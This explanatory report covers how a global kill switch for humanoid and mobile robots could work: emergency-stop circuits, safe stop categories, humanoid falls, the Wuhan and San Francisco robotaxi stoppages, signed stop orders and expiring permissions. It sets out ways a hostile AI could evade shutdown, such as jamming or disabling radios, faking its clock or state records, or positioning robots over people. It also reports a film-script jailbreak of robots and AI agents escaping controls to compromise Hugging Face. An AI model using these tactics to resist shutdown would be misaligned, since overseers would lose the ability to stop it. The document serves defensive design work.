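# Global kill switches for autonomous robots: how they could work, how they could be verified, and whether they could stop a hostile AI takeover

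## What a global robot shutdown would have to do

A kill switch is any mechanism that lets authorised people stop a machine or an AI system, whatever its current instructions. A global kill switch for robots would let them stop humanoids and other mobile robots everywhere, even those controlled by a hostile AI. No such mechanism exists. Individual robots have emergency stops, which are controls on or near the machine that halt its hazardous motion. Some manufacturers can also connect over the internet to robots they have sold, but nothing links these arrangements across manufacturers and countries.

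A global robot shutdown has become a less abstract idea because robots have changed. For decades, factory robots repeated fixed programs inside cages, and engineers kept people safe by knowing in advance where the robots' arms would go. In *AI robots can go rogue*, Barez (2026) contrasts those machines with the ones now entering hospitals and homes, which run on foundation models, the general-purpose AI behind chatbots. These newer robots are examples of embodied AI, meaning AI that perceives and acts through a physical machine. When asked to clean up a spill, such a robot interprets the kitchen in front of it and plans on the spot. Nobody can map its movements beforehand, so the people around it depend more on being able to stop it.

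### The parts of a robot

*The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2025) describes a teardown of the G1, a humanoid sold by the Chinese manufacturer Unitree. The main circuit board, behind the chest plate, distributes power and coordinates the rest of the machine. Power transistors regulate the current from the battery, and motor controllers meter it out to the motors that move each joint. The G1 has 29 separately driven joints in its body, or 43 with its two hands.

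Cameras, microphones, laser scanners (LiDAR) and force sensors collect data about a robot's surroundings, and other sensors track the position of its limbs. A module on the main board handles Wi-Fi and Bluetooth. Some robots also have a mobile-phone connection. *Beyond Model Jailbreak* (2025), a security study of Unitree's Go2 robot dog, lists 4G among the robot's connections, so a Go2 can stay online far from any Wi-Fi network.

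The G1's software runs on an eight-core processor on its main board. One master program starts, stops and restarts about two dozen others, including the one that controls walking and the one that downloads updates. All of these programs run on top of firmware, the low-level software that operates a device's hardware.

AI can control a robot's body more or less directly. *Physical AI* (2026) describes a walking system called Gallant, in which a neural network on the G1's onboard Nvidia computer combines laser scans with the state of the joints and produces joint commands that can take the robot up stairs, across gaps and under low obstacles. The American company Figure gives the AI even more direct control. Its *Introducing Helix 02* describes a single neural network that links every onboard sensor to every actuator, the parts that move the body. Even then, the network only produces commands,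 and the robot needs a motor controller and electric current to turn them into motion. A device that disables the motor controller or cuts the current can stop the robot whatever the AI commands.

### On board or in a data centre

Some of a robot's computing has to happen on the robot, because a slow network would delay the adjustments that keep it balanced. The heavier work of understanding a scene and planning a task can happen elsewhere. Google DeepMind offers both arrangements. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) presents Gemini Robotics ER 2, a reasoning model that plans tasks lasting several minutes and is available to developers through Google's online services. The company also has a smaller model for robots that must work without an internet connection. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* lists that model as available only to trusted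 testers.

When a robot's model runs in a data centre, people can intervene there as well as at the robot. In the setup described in LiveKit's *Remote inference*, a software vendor's guide, the robot streams video and joint positions to the data centre, where a model computes the next action and sends it back. Whoever runs the data centre can interrupt this exchange for a whole fleet, meaning all the robots that one operator or manufacturer can reach through the same control system. If the model runs on board, a stop has to reach each robot's own hardware.

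Cutting a robot off from the server that runs its AI stops new plans from arriving, but if the motion controller is on board, the robot stays powered and can still move its limbs. *Pixel* (2026) describes a mobile robot that can run the same AI on its own laptop or on a remote server. The AI sends short batches of actions, and the robot carries out one batch while the AI computes the next. In both modes, the software that queues those actions and controls the whole body stays on the robot. *FRoM-W1* (2026) splits the work similarly, with a language model on a separate workstation and the motion controller on the humanoid's own computer.

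It is unclear which arrangement will become more common. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip industry, expects the biggest builders of robot models, such as Nvidia and Google DeepMind, to run their models mostly in data centres and keep only a small model on the robot for low-level control and safety. It thinks smaller firms such as Dyna and Sunday may start with on-board models, because their first robots work in narrow, controlled settings. But Google also has an on-device model, which suggests that customers want both. A shutdown scheme that works for only one arrangement would miss a substantial share of the world's robots.

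### How many robots there are

Makers shipped about 13,000 humanoid robots worldwide in 2025, according to the market research firm Omdia (TechNode, 2026). The top three makers were all Chinese. AgiBot shipped 5,168, Unitree 4,200 and UBTECH 1,000.

China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology expects the country to produce more than 100,000 humanoid robots in 2026. Gan Xiaobin, a ministry official, gave this forecast in July (Xinhua, *China's output of humanoid robot to exceed 100,000 this year*, 2026). Wei Wei, another ministry official, repeated it on 19 October and said that production had passed 40,000 by the end of June, across more than 400 models (Zhang, *China expects humanoid robot production to exceed 100,000 units this year*, 2026).

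Market trackers count far fewer robots than the ministry does for the same six months. For the first half of 2026, TechNode (2026) gave world shipments of about 19,100 in an August report, and Counterpoint Research (2026) counted more than 22,000. IDC found that China alone shipped over 19,000, or 77.9% of the total (TechNode, *China accounts for 77.9% of global humanoid robot shipments in H1*, 2026), which implies roughly 24,400 worldwide. The ministry counts production, which includes robots still in warehouses, and it may also count machines that the trackers leave out, but the gap is too large to treat any single figure as firm.

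The latest count, from Counterpoint in early December, is more than 38,000 humanoid robots shipped in the first nine months of 2026 (IT之家, *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台*, 2026). Adding Omdia's total for 2025 gives about 51,000 in under two years, though this sum is rough because the two firms may define a humanoid differently. Most of these robots are not yet doing critical work. According to Counterpoint, more than 60% of first-half shipments went to entertainment, research and the production of training data, 13% to manufacturing, and 5% to warehouses and logistics.

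Humanoids are also a small share of all robots. China's factories alone have around 2 million industrial robots in operation, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *China Makes AI-powered Robots Core of National Strategy* (2026). A kill switch for mobile robots would not stop most of them. That may be acceptable, since an arm bolted to a factory floor cannot move around, but a hostile AI could still use the arms for manufacturing.

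### What can stop a robot today

Besides the emergency stop, the main way to shut down robots is through the manufacturer's connection to them. Mayoral-Vilches found that the G1 keeps permanent links to outside servers, sends them detailed data about its state, and has a standing service for software updates. A company that can replace a robot's software can presumably also send software that makes it stand still. However, it can only do this to its own robots, and only while they are online.

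Regulators have not filled the gap. In December 2026 the Chinese ministry proposed nine mandatory standards for humanoids. One would require a one-click off switch, which *Humanoid robot ethics standard* (Stan, 2026) describes as turning off the robot's emotional mode so that users do not grow too attached to it. The switch would not stop the robot's motion. The other eight proposals cover areas such as electrical and mechanical safety, cryptography and data recording, and are still open for public comment.

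AI software without a body has no master switch either. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* points out that a company can turn off individual servers, but that powerful AI systems run across many computers at once. Salesforce, a business software company, sells an "Agent Kill Switch", but it can halt only a single AI agent or, in an emergency, one customer's entire account.

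### Malfunction, hijacking and hostile AI

People might want to stop robots for very different reasons, and a mechanism that copes with one may be useless against another.

When a robot malfunctions, nobody is trying to prevent it from being stopped. Barez gives the example of a robot pouring from a kettle. The same tilt and flow are harmless over a mug but disastrous over a child's hand, and today's models are poor at judging the difference in real time. Usually only one robot malfunctions, and someone nearby can stop it. But a faulty update could make thousands malfunction at once, which is the strongest everyday reason for a fleet-wide stop.

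Hijacking adds a human opponent. Barez and colleagues took control of several AI-driven robots using only text prompts. The robots refused a plain order to hit someone, but they stopped refusing when the researchers presented their request as dialogue for a film script. A commercial robot dog then picked out crowds as the best places to put an explosive. A hijacker has a reason to block the stop order and may have the skill to jam a radio link or disable a receiver. But human attackers are limited in time and number, and the police can arrest them.

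An AI acting against people is the hardest of these to stop, because the opponent is the software that runs the robots. It may control the onboard computer that receives the stop order, or direct a whole fleet from a data centre, and it can plan for a shutdown long before anyone orders one. The extreme case is a hostile takeover, in which an AI system acting against human wishes gains power that people cannot take back. No robot fleet has done this, but Axios describes a smaller precedent in software, in which AI agents escaped their intended controls and together compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Axios adds that researchers do not yet know whether people can stop a system built to evade them.

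Someone watching a robot strike a bystander could not tell at first which of these had happened. A shutdown that waits for a diagnosis will often come too late, so the mechanism has to be designed to work against an opponent, even if there turns out not to be one.

### The requirements

Coverage is the share of all relevant robots that a shutdown would actually stop. With 100,000 robots in the world, 95% coverage would leave 5,000 running, and these would not be a random sample if a hostile AI chose them. High coverage is easier to reach because the industry is concentrated. By Counterpoint's count, five makers shipped 85% of the humanoids sold in the third quarter of 2026, so agreements with those companies would cover most new humanoids, but would still miss about 2,400 of the 16,000 sold that quarter. Calculating coverage also requires knowing how many robots exist, and nobody does, as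 the conflicting counts show. The Chinese ethics proposal would give each robot a tamper-proof identifier, which could help with a register, although its stated purpose is to trace responsibility after an incident.

The response time of a global shutdown has to include the time people take to decide whether to use it. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI set up a procedure in which an AI monitor alerts staff to dangerous behaviour, and the staff must pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. Half an hour may be quick enough against an intrusion that builds up over a day, but a person standing next to a robot holding a kettle may need it to halt in a fraction of a second. Only a local emergency stop can act that fast, so a global mechanism would have to supplement local stops rather than replace them.

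Each robot must also be able to check that a stop order came from authorised people and that nobody altered it on the way. The usual tool is a cryptographic signature, and the people or bodies whose signatures the robots accept are called keyholders. Robots must check restart messages in the same way, because an AI that could forge one could undo the stop.

The stop must also not depend on the AI it is meant to stop. Current designs do not meet this requirement. Parada describes a safety feature of Gemini Robotics ER 2 in which the model detects people nearby and brings the robot to a safe stop when someone comes too close. This feature helps only if the model is working properly. Mayoral-Vilches found that one chip in the G1 is the main platform for high-level control, running AI and managing the other software. A stop order that arrived through that chip would therefore pass through a computer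 the AI might control. Barez argues for safety layers that do not rely on the AI being right, including a physical brake.

A global shutdown would have to stop each robot and leave it in a safe state, meaning one in which being stopped does no harm. Cutting the power is enough for a wheeled cart, but a humanoid on a staircase would fall.

Preventing misuse makes several of these requirements harder to meet. A mechanism that can halt every robot on Earth would attract criminals and hostile governments, and honest keyholders can make mistakes. An unwarranted shutdown does little harm while most humanoids perform in shows or sit in laboratories, but it will do much more once hospitals and warehouses rely on them. Requiring several keyholders to agree makes an unwarranted shutdown less likely but slows a justified one.

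Finally, outsiders need proof that the mechanism works. Chinese manufacturers shipped more than 97% of the world's humanoids in the first half of 2026 by the August estimate, so other countries would mostly rely on switches inside Chinese machines, and China would want assurance that foreigners could not use those switches against it. Global Times' *China's MIIT proposes mandatory ethics standard* (2026) notes that from 29 December 2026 exporters will need a Chinese licence to ship certain legged robots abroad, because the machines can be used for military tasks such as reconnaissance and bomb disposal. The most convincing demonstration would be to stop every robot in the world at once, which no government or business is likely to allow. Inspectors would therefore have to rely on tests of samples and on attestation, which is cryptographic proof from a device about which hardware and software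 it is running.

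## How stopping affects a robot and its surroundings

A global stop order can only trigger an action each robot can already perform. On factory robots, this is the emergency stop, which is effective even when the main computer is not working properly. It is much less effective on robots that need power to stay upright.

### From the button to the motor

The emergency stop on a robot arm is usually a red button on a dedicated circuit. A small current flows through the button while the robot is running. Pressing the button breaks the circuit, and a safety controller stops the motors when it detects that the current is gone. A severed cable has the same effect, so most wiring faults stop the robot rather than leave it running with a button that doesn't work.

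Doosan Robotics' *Safety-rated Stop Function*, a manual page from a Korean maker of robot arms, describes the rest of the chain from button to motor. The button is on the handheld control unit or is wired to a dedicated safety terminal. Pressing it triggers one of two functions in the drives, the electronics that feed current to the motors. Safe Torque Off blocks the signals that switch the drive's power transistors, so the motor cannot produce turning force. Safe Stop 1 slows the motor before blocking those signals.

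Safe Torque Off leaves the supply voltage connected, which makes it cheaper and faster than opening an external power switch, according to Schneider Electric's *Definitions*. But it does not brake the motor, which coasts to a halt unless an outside force keeps it turning. A raised arm, for example, sinks under gravity when the torque disappears unless a mechanical brake holds the joint.

Doosan Robotics puts the rate of dangerous failures in this circuit, which would disable the emergency stop, at 2.87 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, or about one in 4,000 years of continuous running. Across 100,000 robots running day and night, that would mean one such failure roughly every two weeks, which a global shutdown could easily tolerate. However, the figure covers only parts that break by chance, and deliberate tampering could be far more common.

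A separate circuit also keeps the stop independent of the AI. An emergency stop must override every other function in every operating mode, according to *Emergency stop considerations*, a summary of the rules by the motor maker JVL. A program on the AI's computer could not guarantee that.

A radio receiver connected to the safety terminal could stop the robot remotely in the same way as the emergency stop button, without relying on the AI computer. This works only on robots that have such a safety circuit, and only if the AI cannot change the circuit's settings.

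### Three kinds of stop

IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, sorts stops into three categories. *Stop Categories*, by the Danish robot-arm maker Universal Robots, defines them. A category 0 stop removes power immediately. A category 1 stop brings the robot to a controlled halt and then removes power. A category 2 stop also brings it to a controlled halt but leaves the power on.

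An immediate power cut is the simplest way to stop a robot and relies on the fewest parts, but it can also be the most violent. Control Design's *How machines stop in emergency situations* recommends braking before the power goes off on machines with a lot of momentum, where an abrupt stop would hurt people or damage the machine. The red button on a Universal Robots arm also brakes the arm before cutting the power.

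Leaving the power on works well when a robot only needs to pause. When someone walks through a light curtain (a row of beams around the work area), the same company's arm stops and holds its position under power while a safety function checks that it stays still. The arm can resume automatically once the person has left.

According to Lenze's *Stop categories*, a guide from a German drive manufacturer, the rules do not allow this powered standstill as an emergency stop. They permit only the two kinds of stop that end with the power off. The reason is that a fault or a hostile program can set the robot moving again as long as the drives have power. Kollmorgen, another drive manufacturer, adds that an emergency stop must not create further hazards and that resetting the button must not restart the machine. Someone must give a separate command to restart it.

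### Why a humanoid falls

A standing humanoid may topple when its power is off, even with every joint braked, but everything above assumes that a robot without power stays where it is. *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards* (Prather and Keller, 2025), a report from a study group at the engineering association IEEE, points out that the specialised robot safety standards make the same assumption. They cover robots that are bolted down or rest on a stable base.

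The average humanoid in the group's data is 163 cm tall and weighs 66 kg. Nearly all models have a hard shell of metal, carbon fibre or plastic. If a robot of average size has its centre of mass about halfway up its body, a fall releases roughly 450 joules, about as much as a 25 kg sack of cement dropped from just under two metres. Prather and Keller warn that a collapsing robot could trap a pet, a toddler or an elderly person underneath it.

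So none of the three categories fits a balancing robot well. An immediate power cut makes it fall. A powered standstill keeps it upright, but breaks the rule for emergency stops and lets whatever is controlling the motors keep using them. A controlled halt followed by a power cut can work if the robot first sits, kneels or lies down, but the robot needs software to stay balanced for the several seconds this takes.

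The IEEE group sketched a scale for how robots might respond to an emergency stop, a fault or a loss of power. It is an example for future standards committees and has no official force. The right-hand column of the table below adds what each response depends on.

| Level | What the robot does | What must still work |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Cuts power to everything at once | Only the power cut itself |
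| 1 | Brakes its joints | The brakes |
| 2 | Curls up, whatever is around it | Motors, power and a stored routine |
| 3 | Looks around, plans and moves to a safe state; a variant keeps reserve power for this | Sensors, planning and balance |
| 4 | Moves at all times so that a power loss would endanger nobody | Sensors and planning before the stop |

Stop responses that take more account of the robot's surroundings rely on more software. For an ordinary fault, a robot that checks its surroundings before sitting down is clearly better than one that collapses. Against a hostile AI it may be worse, because the AI could be doing the checking and planning. A hostile AI could also stand a robot over people so that nobody dares to cut its power, for fear that it would fall on them.

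As a compromise, a separate safety processor could run a simple sit-down routine, with a timer that cuts the torque after a few seconds whether or not the robot has finished. Safe Stop 1 works similarly on robot arms, cutting the power after a braking phase. A hostile AI could then interfere for a few seconds at most. But the safety processor would need to sense and control the joints independently, and it would have to handle a balancing problem that is hard even for the main computer, so some robots would still fall.

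Physical design can make those falls less harmful. Prather and Keller suggest soft contact points, a low centre of gravity, airbags and overhead supports in hazardous areas. They also describe a safety zone around the robot with a radius equal to its height, stretched in the direction it is moving. When someone enters the zone, the robot would keep both feet on the ground and stand so that it would fall away from them if its power were cut. For an average humanoid standing still, the zone would cover about eight square metres, which is easy to keep clear in a warehouse but would fill much of a hospital room.

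### What the standards and the law cover

Nobody can yet certify that a humanoid robot stops safely, because the tests do not exist. Prather and Keller found no shared definition of stability in the standards and no standard test for whether a robot's balance control works as a safety function. Most measures of stability describe how close a robot is to falling at one moment. A safe stop also requires predicting whether the next few movements will make it fall.

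The usual reliability figures do not help much either. Failures per hour is a sensible measure for a relay, which either works or is broken, but a humanoid can fall on a wet floor with every component working. The IEEE group therefore proposes behavioural tests, including one in which testers knock the robot off balance and record the force of the impact and the robot's final pose. Even these tests would miss some cases, because there are far more combinations of task, floor and disturbance than anyone could test.

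The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) is working on the first safety standard for such machines, ISO 25785-1. It covers industrial mobile robots, legged or wheeled, that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. In mid-2026 the text was a committee draft, an early version that national experts were still reviewing. *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built*, from Novanta, a components maker helping to develop the standard, says work began in July 2025 on a three-year timetable. That suggests publication around mid-2028.

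The standard will apply only in workplaces that restrict public access, so it will not cover homes, shops or hospitals. ISO has a separate standard for service robots, ISO 13482, whose new edition had reached the final approval stage by mid-2026. ISO 13482 excludes medical uses, so a humanoid that lifts patients in a hospital could fall outside both standards.

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), will apply sooner, replacing an older directive on 20 January 2027. It requires an emergency stop that halts the dangerous process as quickly as possible "without creating additional risks". The stop may trigger protective movements where necessary, which seems to allow a humanoid to kneel before its power goes off. Once someone has given a stop command, nothing may prevent the machine from stopping.

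Other parts of the regulation are harder for a humanoid to meet. A machine must be stable enough not to fall over during any action involving it. A failure of its power supply or network connection must not cause a hazard, and the machine must not drop anything it is holding. Prather and Keller argue that the risk of an actively balancing robot falling can be reduced but not eliminated. It is unclear how strictly European authorities will interpret these rules for two-legged machines. A manufacturer might also try to use an exception for machines on which an emergency stop would not reduce the risk.

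Under the regulation, connecting a machine to a remote device must not lead to a hazardous situation, so a remote kill switch that made humanoids collapse onto people could be unlawful. Control systems must also withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attacks. But the regulation exempts machines built specially for military or police purposes and research machines for temporary use in laboratories. Road vehicles, including robotaxis, mostly come under other rules.

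The European Commission has until 2 August 2028 to add the EU's more detailed rules for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation, according to *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) by EUROGIP, a French body that follows workplace safety in Europe. In the meantime, the regulation's basic safety requirements still apply to machines that use AI.

### Wuhan, 31 March 2026

No one has stopped a large fleet of humanoids at once. The closest evidence comes from robotaxis, which are heavier and faster than humanoids but do not fall over when they stop.

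On the evening of 31 March 2026, driverless cars from Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the Chinese technology company Baidu, stopped on roads across Wuhan. Police received the first reports at 8:57 p.m., according to Caixin's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). A traffic officer said at least 100 cars had stopped, according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). Apollo Go had over 1,000 driverless vehicles in the city, according to Singh, in *Robotaxi chaos in China as Baidu cars stall mid-traffic after system glitch*. If the officer's count was roughly complete, about a tenth of the fleet stopped.

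Police reported no injuries. The doors still opened, but some passengers were afraid to step out into heavy traffic and called the police instead. Reuters cited local reports that some people stayed in the cars for nearly two hours. Gioino (2026), in *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch*, notes that some of the cars had stopped on overpasses and elevated roads. Stopping did little harm to passengers who could walk to the pavement, but those on an elevated road at night had to choose between staying in a stationary car and stepping out into moving traffic.

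Baidu's support staff could not keep up. FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) relays one passenger's account. He read on the screen that he should keep his seat belt on and that help would arrive within about five minutes. After ten minutes nobody had come, so he pressed the SOS button, reached an agent and got out. According to 凤凰网科技's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026), the system repeatedly cut off another passenger's emergency calls, he rang the customer line more than 20 times before anyone answered, and the rescue staff were slow to arrive.

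Baidu had not published its findings on the cause by September. Police called it a system failure, and 凤凰网科技 described a fault in the company's cloud system. FintecDaily reported that an industry source had told Chinese media the cars had probably run a safety self-check and stopped as a precaution. These explanations are compatible, since a cloud fault could have triggered the self-check.

The stoppage lasted an evening, and Apollo Go suspended its service throughout Wuhan the next day. In April, Chinese authorities stopped issuing new permits for highly automated vehicles and told local governments to carry out safety reviews. The Straits Times' *China suspends new autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* reports that companies could not add robotaxis, start new test projects or expand to new cities. The review ended in late June, and by 23 July some cities had started issuing permits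 again, according to The Straits Times' *China resumes issuing robotaxi licences after long freeze* (2026). In early August, Apollo Go's cars became available again in three Wuhan districts, mostly on quieter suburban roads.

The Wuhan incident is good evidence about the effects of a mass stop, but only weak evidence that one would work against a hostile AI. A single fault apparently stopped many cars at once without anyone giving an order, which suggests that a mass stop is technically easy. However, the cars were probably built to stop when something went wrong, and nothing was trying to keep them moving.

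### San Francisco, 20 December 2025

Three months earlier, a power cut had caused a different kind of stoppage in San Francisco. Nearly a third of the city lost electricity, and traffic lights went dark along major roads. According to the robotaxi company Waymo's own account, *Autonomously navigating the real world*, its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark lights that day, and so many asked for confirmation at about the same time that a backlog formed. Cars waiting for an answer added to the traffic jams.

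Gioino put Waymo's fleet at 800 to 1,000 robotaxis. The company had designed the confirmation step as a precaution when the fleet was smaller, and it had worked in smaller outages. A kill switch could run into the same problem if a person had to approve how each robot should stop, because a procedure that takes a minute per robot is reasonable for ten robots but far too slow for 100,000.

The self-driving industry uses the term "minimal risk condition" for the state that a car should reach when it cannot continue. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Smith wants a minimum standard for what counts, and he points to the Waymo cars that stopped in junctions and traffic lanes. A car is not in a safe state if it pauses in a live lane where a human driver would not. Smith also noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others, so clearing the road could require moving them in a particular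 order.

As the power cut continued, Waymo paused its service and gave the fleet a better instruction: pull over, park appropriately and return to the depots in waves. Unlike in the Wuhan stoppage, the cars in this deliberate fleet-wide stop were meant to find a suitable place first. However, the stop relied on working communications and on driving software that followed the instruction. The humanoid that has to kneel before losing power presents the same problem, because the gentlest stop depends most on the machine carrying out commands correctly.

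During a blackout, police and other emergency responders had to physically move cars that did not clear the road by themselves, when the city already needed the responders elsewhere. Mary Ellen Carroll, the head of San Francisco's emergency management department, complained about this at a hearing on 2 March 2026. She said responders were becoming "a default roadside assistance" service, as Gioino reported.

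Recovery after a global robot shutdown would be a much bigger job. Suppose 100,000 humanoids stopped and two people needed half an hour to reach each one, make it safe and move it out of the way. That would take 100,000 person-hours, or 12,500 eight-hour shifts, before anyone had inspected or restarted a robot. People nearby could do much of this work if they knew how to release a brake or lift a fallen robot without hurting themselves. If the shutdown included robotaxis and delivery vehicles, they might also block the roads for recovery crews.

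### A patient and a staircase

If a humanoid suddenly loses power while lifting a patient out of bed and its joints have no brakes, its arms go limp and the patient drops. If the joints do have brakes, the arms lock around the patient, and the robot may then topple while still holding them. Helping an elderly person out of bed is already beyond the existing standard for robots that work in contact with people, according to Prather and Keller.

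Keeping the power on is safer for the patient in the short term, but the software still controls the robot, and the battery will eventually run out. The best response is to lower the patient back onto the bed, let go, move back and then shut down. That could take ten seconds or more, and the robot has to locate the bed.

A lifting robot would be much easier to stop safely if it had a wide wheeled base instead of legs, and brakes that close when the power fails. It could freeze in place, leaving the patient uncomfortable but not at risk of falling, and a nurse could free them with a manual release. The European Union regulation already requires machinery instructions to describe, where relevant, how to rescue people immediately and gently. A hospital that wanted lifting robots it could safely switch off would have good reason to avoid legged ones.

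Stopping safely is harder on stairs, because the robot may have nowhere flat to kneel. If an average humanoid carrying a 15 kg box falls the full height of a three-metre flight, it releases about 2,400 joules, roughly five times as much as when it falls over on level ground. It could also hit anyone below. Freezing helps only if the locked pose is stable, and curling up on a step could start the robot rolling.

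The robot could instead put the box down and sit on the stairs, or walk on to the next landing. It could also hold the handrail with a hand that stays locked without power, if the rail can bear its weight. Each option takes time and requires the robot to know it is on a staircase. A simple safety processor might manage this if the robot kept a continuous record of whether it was on stairs or holding a person, but a hostile AI might be able to falsify that record.

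A conveyor belt that keeps running after its robots have stopped will pile goods onto the floor or the robots. For machines designed to work together, the European Union regulation requires stop controls that can also halt related equipment if it would be dangerous to leave it running. A global order aimed only at mobile robots would not halt this equipment unless each site had connected it to the robots' stop controls in advance.

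A stop order could include a deadline instead of demanding an instant halt. Each robot would have a set number of seconds to put down what it was holding and reach a stable position, and then a separate circuit would cut its motor torque whether or not it had finished. Thirty seconds might be fine after a faulty software update. But a hostile AI controlling the robots could do a great deal of damage in that time, so whoever gave the order might choose three seconds and accept that some robots would fall on people or drop them.

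## Getting the order to every robot

Keyholders can stop robots from a distance in two basic ways. They can send every robot a signed stop order, or they can give every robot an expiring permission to operate and then stop renewing it. A robot that receives no messages keeps going under the first design, but under the second it stops when its permission expires.

### A signed stop order

A stop order is a short message that would need to state which robots should stop, how many seconds they have to reach a safe state, and the order's serial number. The keyholders sign it with private keys, which they keep secret, and the robots may require several signatures. Each robot stores the matching public keys, which can check signatures but cannot create them. If anyone changes a single character of the signed message, the check fails.

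Taking a robot apart and reading its public key would not help an attacker forge an order, but replacing the key would make the robot obey the attacker and ignore the real keyholders. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes a switch for data-centre AI chips with the public key built into the circuit, where software cannot rewrite it. However, if someone steals the private key, nobody can change the public key in chips already in use. Petrie suggests using different keys for different batches, so that one theft would not compromise every chip.

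A valid signature does not show that an order is new. An attacker could record a genuine stop order during a drill and broadcast it a year later, or record the restart message and use it to undo a real shutdown. Serial numbers prevent these replay attacks. The robot stores the highest number it has accepted and ignores any message that doesn't have a higher one. The stored number has to survive a power cut, and software must not be able to lower it. Petrie describes a counter made of antifuses, components that a chip can permanently alter once, so the count can only go up.

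After accepting the order, the robot stops and sends back a signed acknowledgement. The keyholders can then count the stopped robots and resend the order to the others. The acknowledgement should come from a receiver separate from the computer that runs the AI, because a hostile AI could confirm the stop and keep the robot moving. The receiver can only confirm that the order arrived, unless it also measures whether current is still flowing to the motors.

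If an order reaches 99% of 100,000 robots, 1,000 keep moving. Repeating the order helps when the failures are temporary. If each attempt missed a random 1%, a second attempt would leave only about ten robots running. But a robot in the hold of a steel ship will miss every attempt, and so will one next to a jammer, which drowns out radio signals with noise. Jamming does not require breaking any cryptography. A hostile AI running on a robot could also turn off the robot's Wi-Fi and mobile connections.

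If a robot failed to acknowledge the order, the keyholders would not know whether it had a flat battery, was in a crate, or was hiding. Petrie rejects "off" signals for AI chips, arguing that no signal can reliably reach a chip that is offline and shielded in an unknown place. Robots would be harder to reach than chips because they can move to a shielded place themselves.

### A permission that expires

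In the second design, a robot needs regular approval to keep moving. It can work much like Petrie's chip switch. A secure chip in the robot generates a random number and sends it to the authorising server. The server signs a permission containing this number and a duration. The chip checks the signature and the number, then starts a countdown. If the countdown reaches zero before a new permission arrives, the chip stops the motors.

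To shut down the robots, the keyholders have the server stop signing permissions. Jamming a robot or hiding it underground no longer keeps it running, because it cannot renew its permission without a signal. The random number prevents anyone from reusing an old permission, because that permission contains an old number. Petrie calculates that after 36 trillion permissions, the chance of a new 128-bit number matching any earlier one would be about 1 in 10²⁵.

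*AuthGuard-R* (2026) describes a similar permission system for individual tasks, in which a gate for robots controlled by language models rejects a mission if its approval has expired or its signature is invalid. The robot therefore stops working if the gate, its clock or the network fails. To keep such failures from creating new dangers, the paper suggests approving a few emergency actions in advance, such as stopping, releasing a dangerous grip, returning to a marked safe position or asking for help. A robot that was lifting a patient when its permission ran out would need a similar pre-approved action, with the same kind of short deadline as a stop order.

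*From LLM Plans to Authorized Motion* (Heydari Shahna, Park and colleagues, 2026) used a simulated 30-tonne excavator to test permission that an operator can withdraw during a movement. Each approval covered one exact movement and worked only once, and a monitor rechecked it every 10 milliseconds. In some tests, the operator closed the dump site while the bucket was unloading. A version that checked permission only at the start dropped up to 1.23 cubic metres of soil on the closed site, compared with at most 0.33 with the monitor.

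The excavator also stopped better when it had a planned stopping movement. Freezing its target position mid-swing pushed the swing motor to 102% of its nominal torque limit, and the machine took up to 6.3 seconds to settle. The planned stop needed at most 74% of the limit and 2.1 seconds. However, the simulation paused while the software calculated that stop, whereas a real excavator would keep moving. The experiment also assumed that attackers could not tamper with the clock or send commands directly to the motors.

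### The clock and the secure chip

A permission that lasts until 2 p.m. is useless if the AI can change the time. Computers usually get the time from their operating system or a network, and an AI that controlled the onboard computer could turn the clock back an hour every hour. The secure chip therefore needs its own trusted clock. This clock can be simple because it only has to measure the time since the last renewal. An ordinary quartz timer drifts by a second or two a day, which hardly matters. If the timer loses power, the chip should treat the permission as expired, so that removing the timer's battery stops the robot.

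Petrie's design doesn't use a clock. Each licence adds to an allowance stored in the chip, every operation uses up part of it, and the chip stops working when none is left. A robot could count the cycles of its motor controller in the same way. At 1,000 cycles per second, 3.6 million cycles would allow an hour of movement. But the allowance limits how long a robot can move, not when, so a hostile AI could keep robots still and use their remaining hour days after the keyholders stopped renewing licences. Petrie's allowance resets to zero whenever the chip loses power, so this tactic would work only with robots that stayed switched on.

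The secure chip also has to control something the robot cannot move without, such as the signal that enables its motor drives. If the chip only sent the main computer a message that the permission had expired, the AI could ignore it. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024), which proposes adding licences to existing AI chips through a firmware update, lists three features the chips would need: a check that new firmware is genuine, a block on reinstalling older versions, and secure memory that keeps its contents without power. Robots would need the same features in the part that controls their motors, and those without them would need new hardware. An attacker with tools might still bypass the chip with a wire.

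### How long the robots keep running

Suppose 100,000 robots have 24-hour permissions and renew them only at expiry, at times spread evenly over the day. If renewals end, half the robots are still running 12 hours later, and the last stops after 24 hours. If the robots instead renew their 24-hour permissions every hour, they all have 23 to 24 hours left when renewals end, so none stops for at least 23 hours.

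Renewing more often therefore makes a shutdown slower, but it also lets a robot lose its connection for 23 hours without stopping. A robot cannot distinguish a network failure from a shutdown, so if every robot can keep working through a 23-hour failure, a real shutdown will also take 23 hours to stop the first one. The table assumes renewals are evenly spread.

| Permission lasts | Robots renew | First robots stop after | Half have stopped after | All have stopped after |
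|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | At expiry | Almost no time | 12 hours | 24 hours |
| 24 hours | Every hour | 23 hours | 23.5 hours | 24 hours |
| 1 hour | Every 10 minutes | 50 minutes | 55 minutes | 1 hour |
| 1 minute | Every 10 seconds | 50 seconds | 55 seconds | 1 minute |

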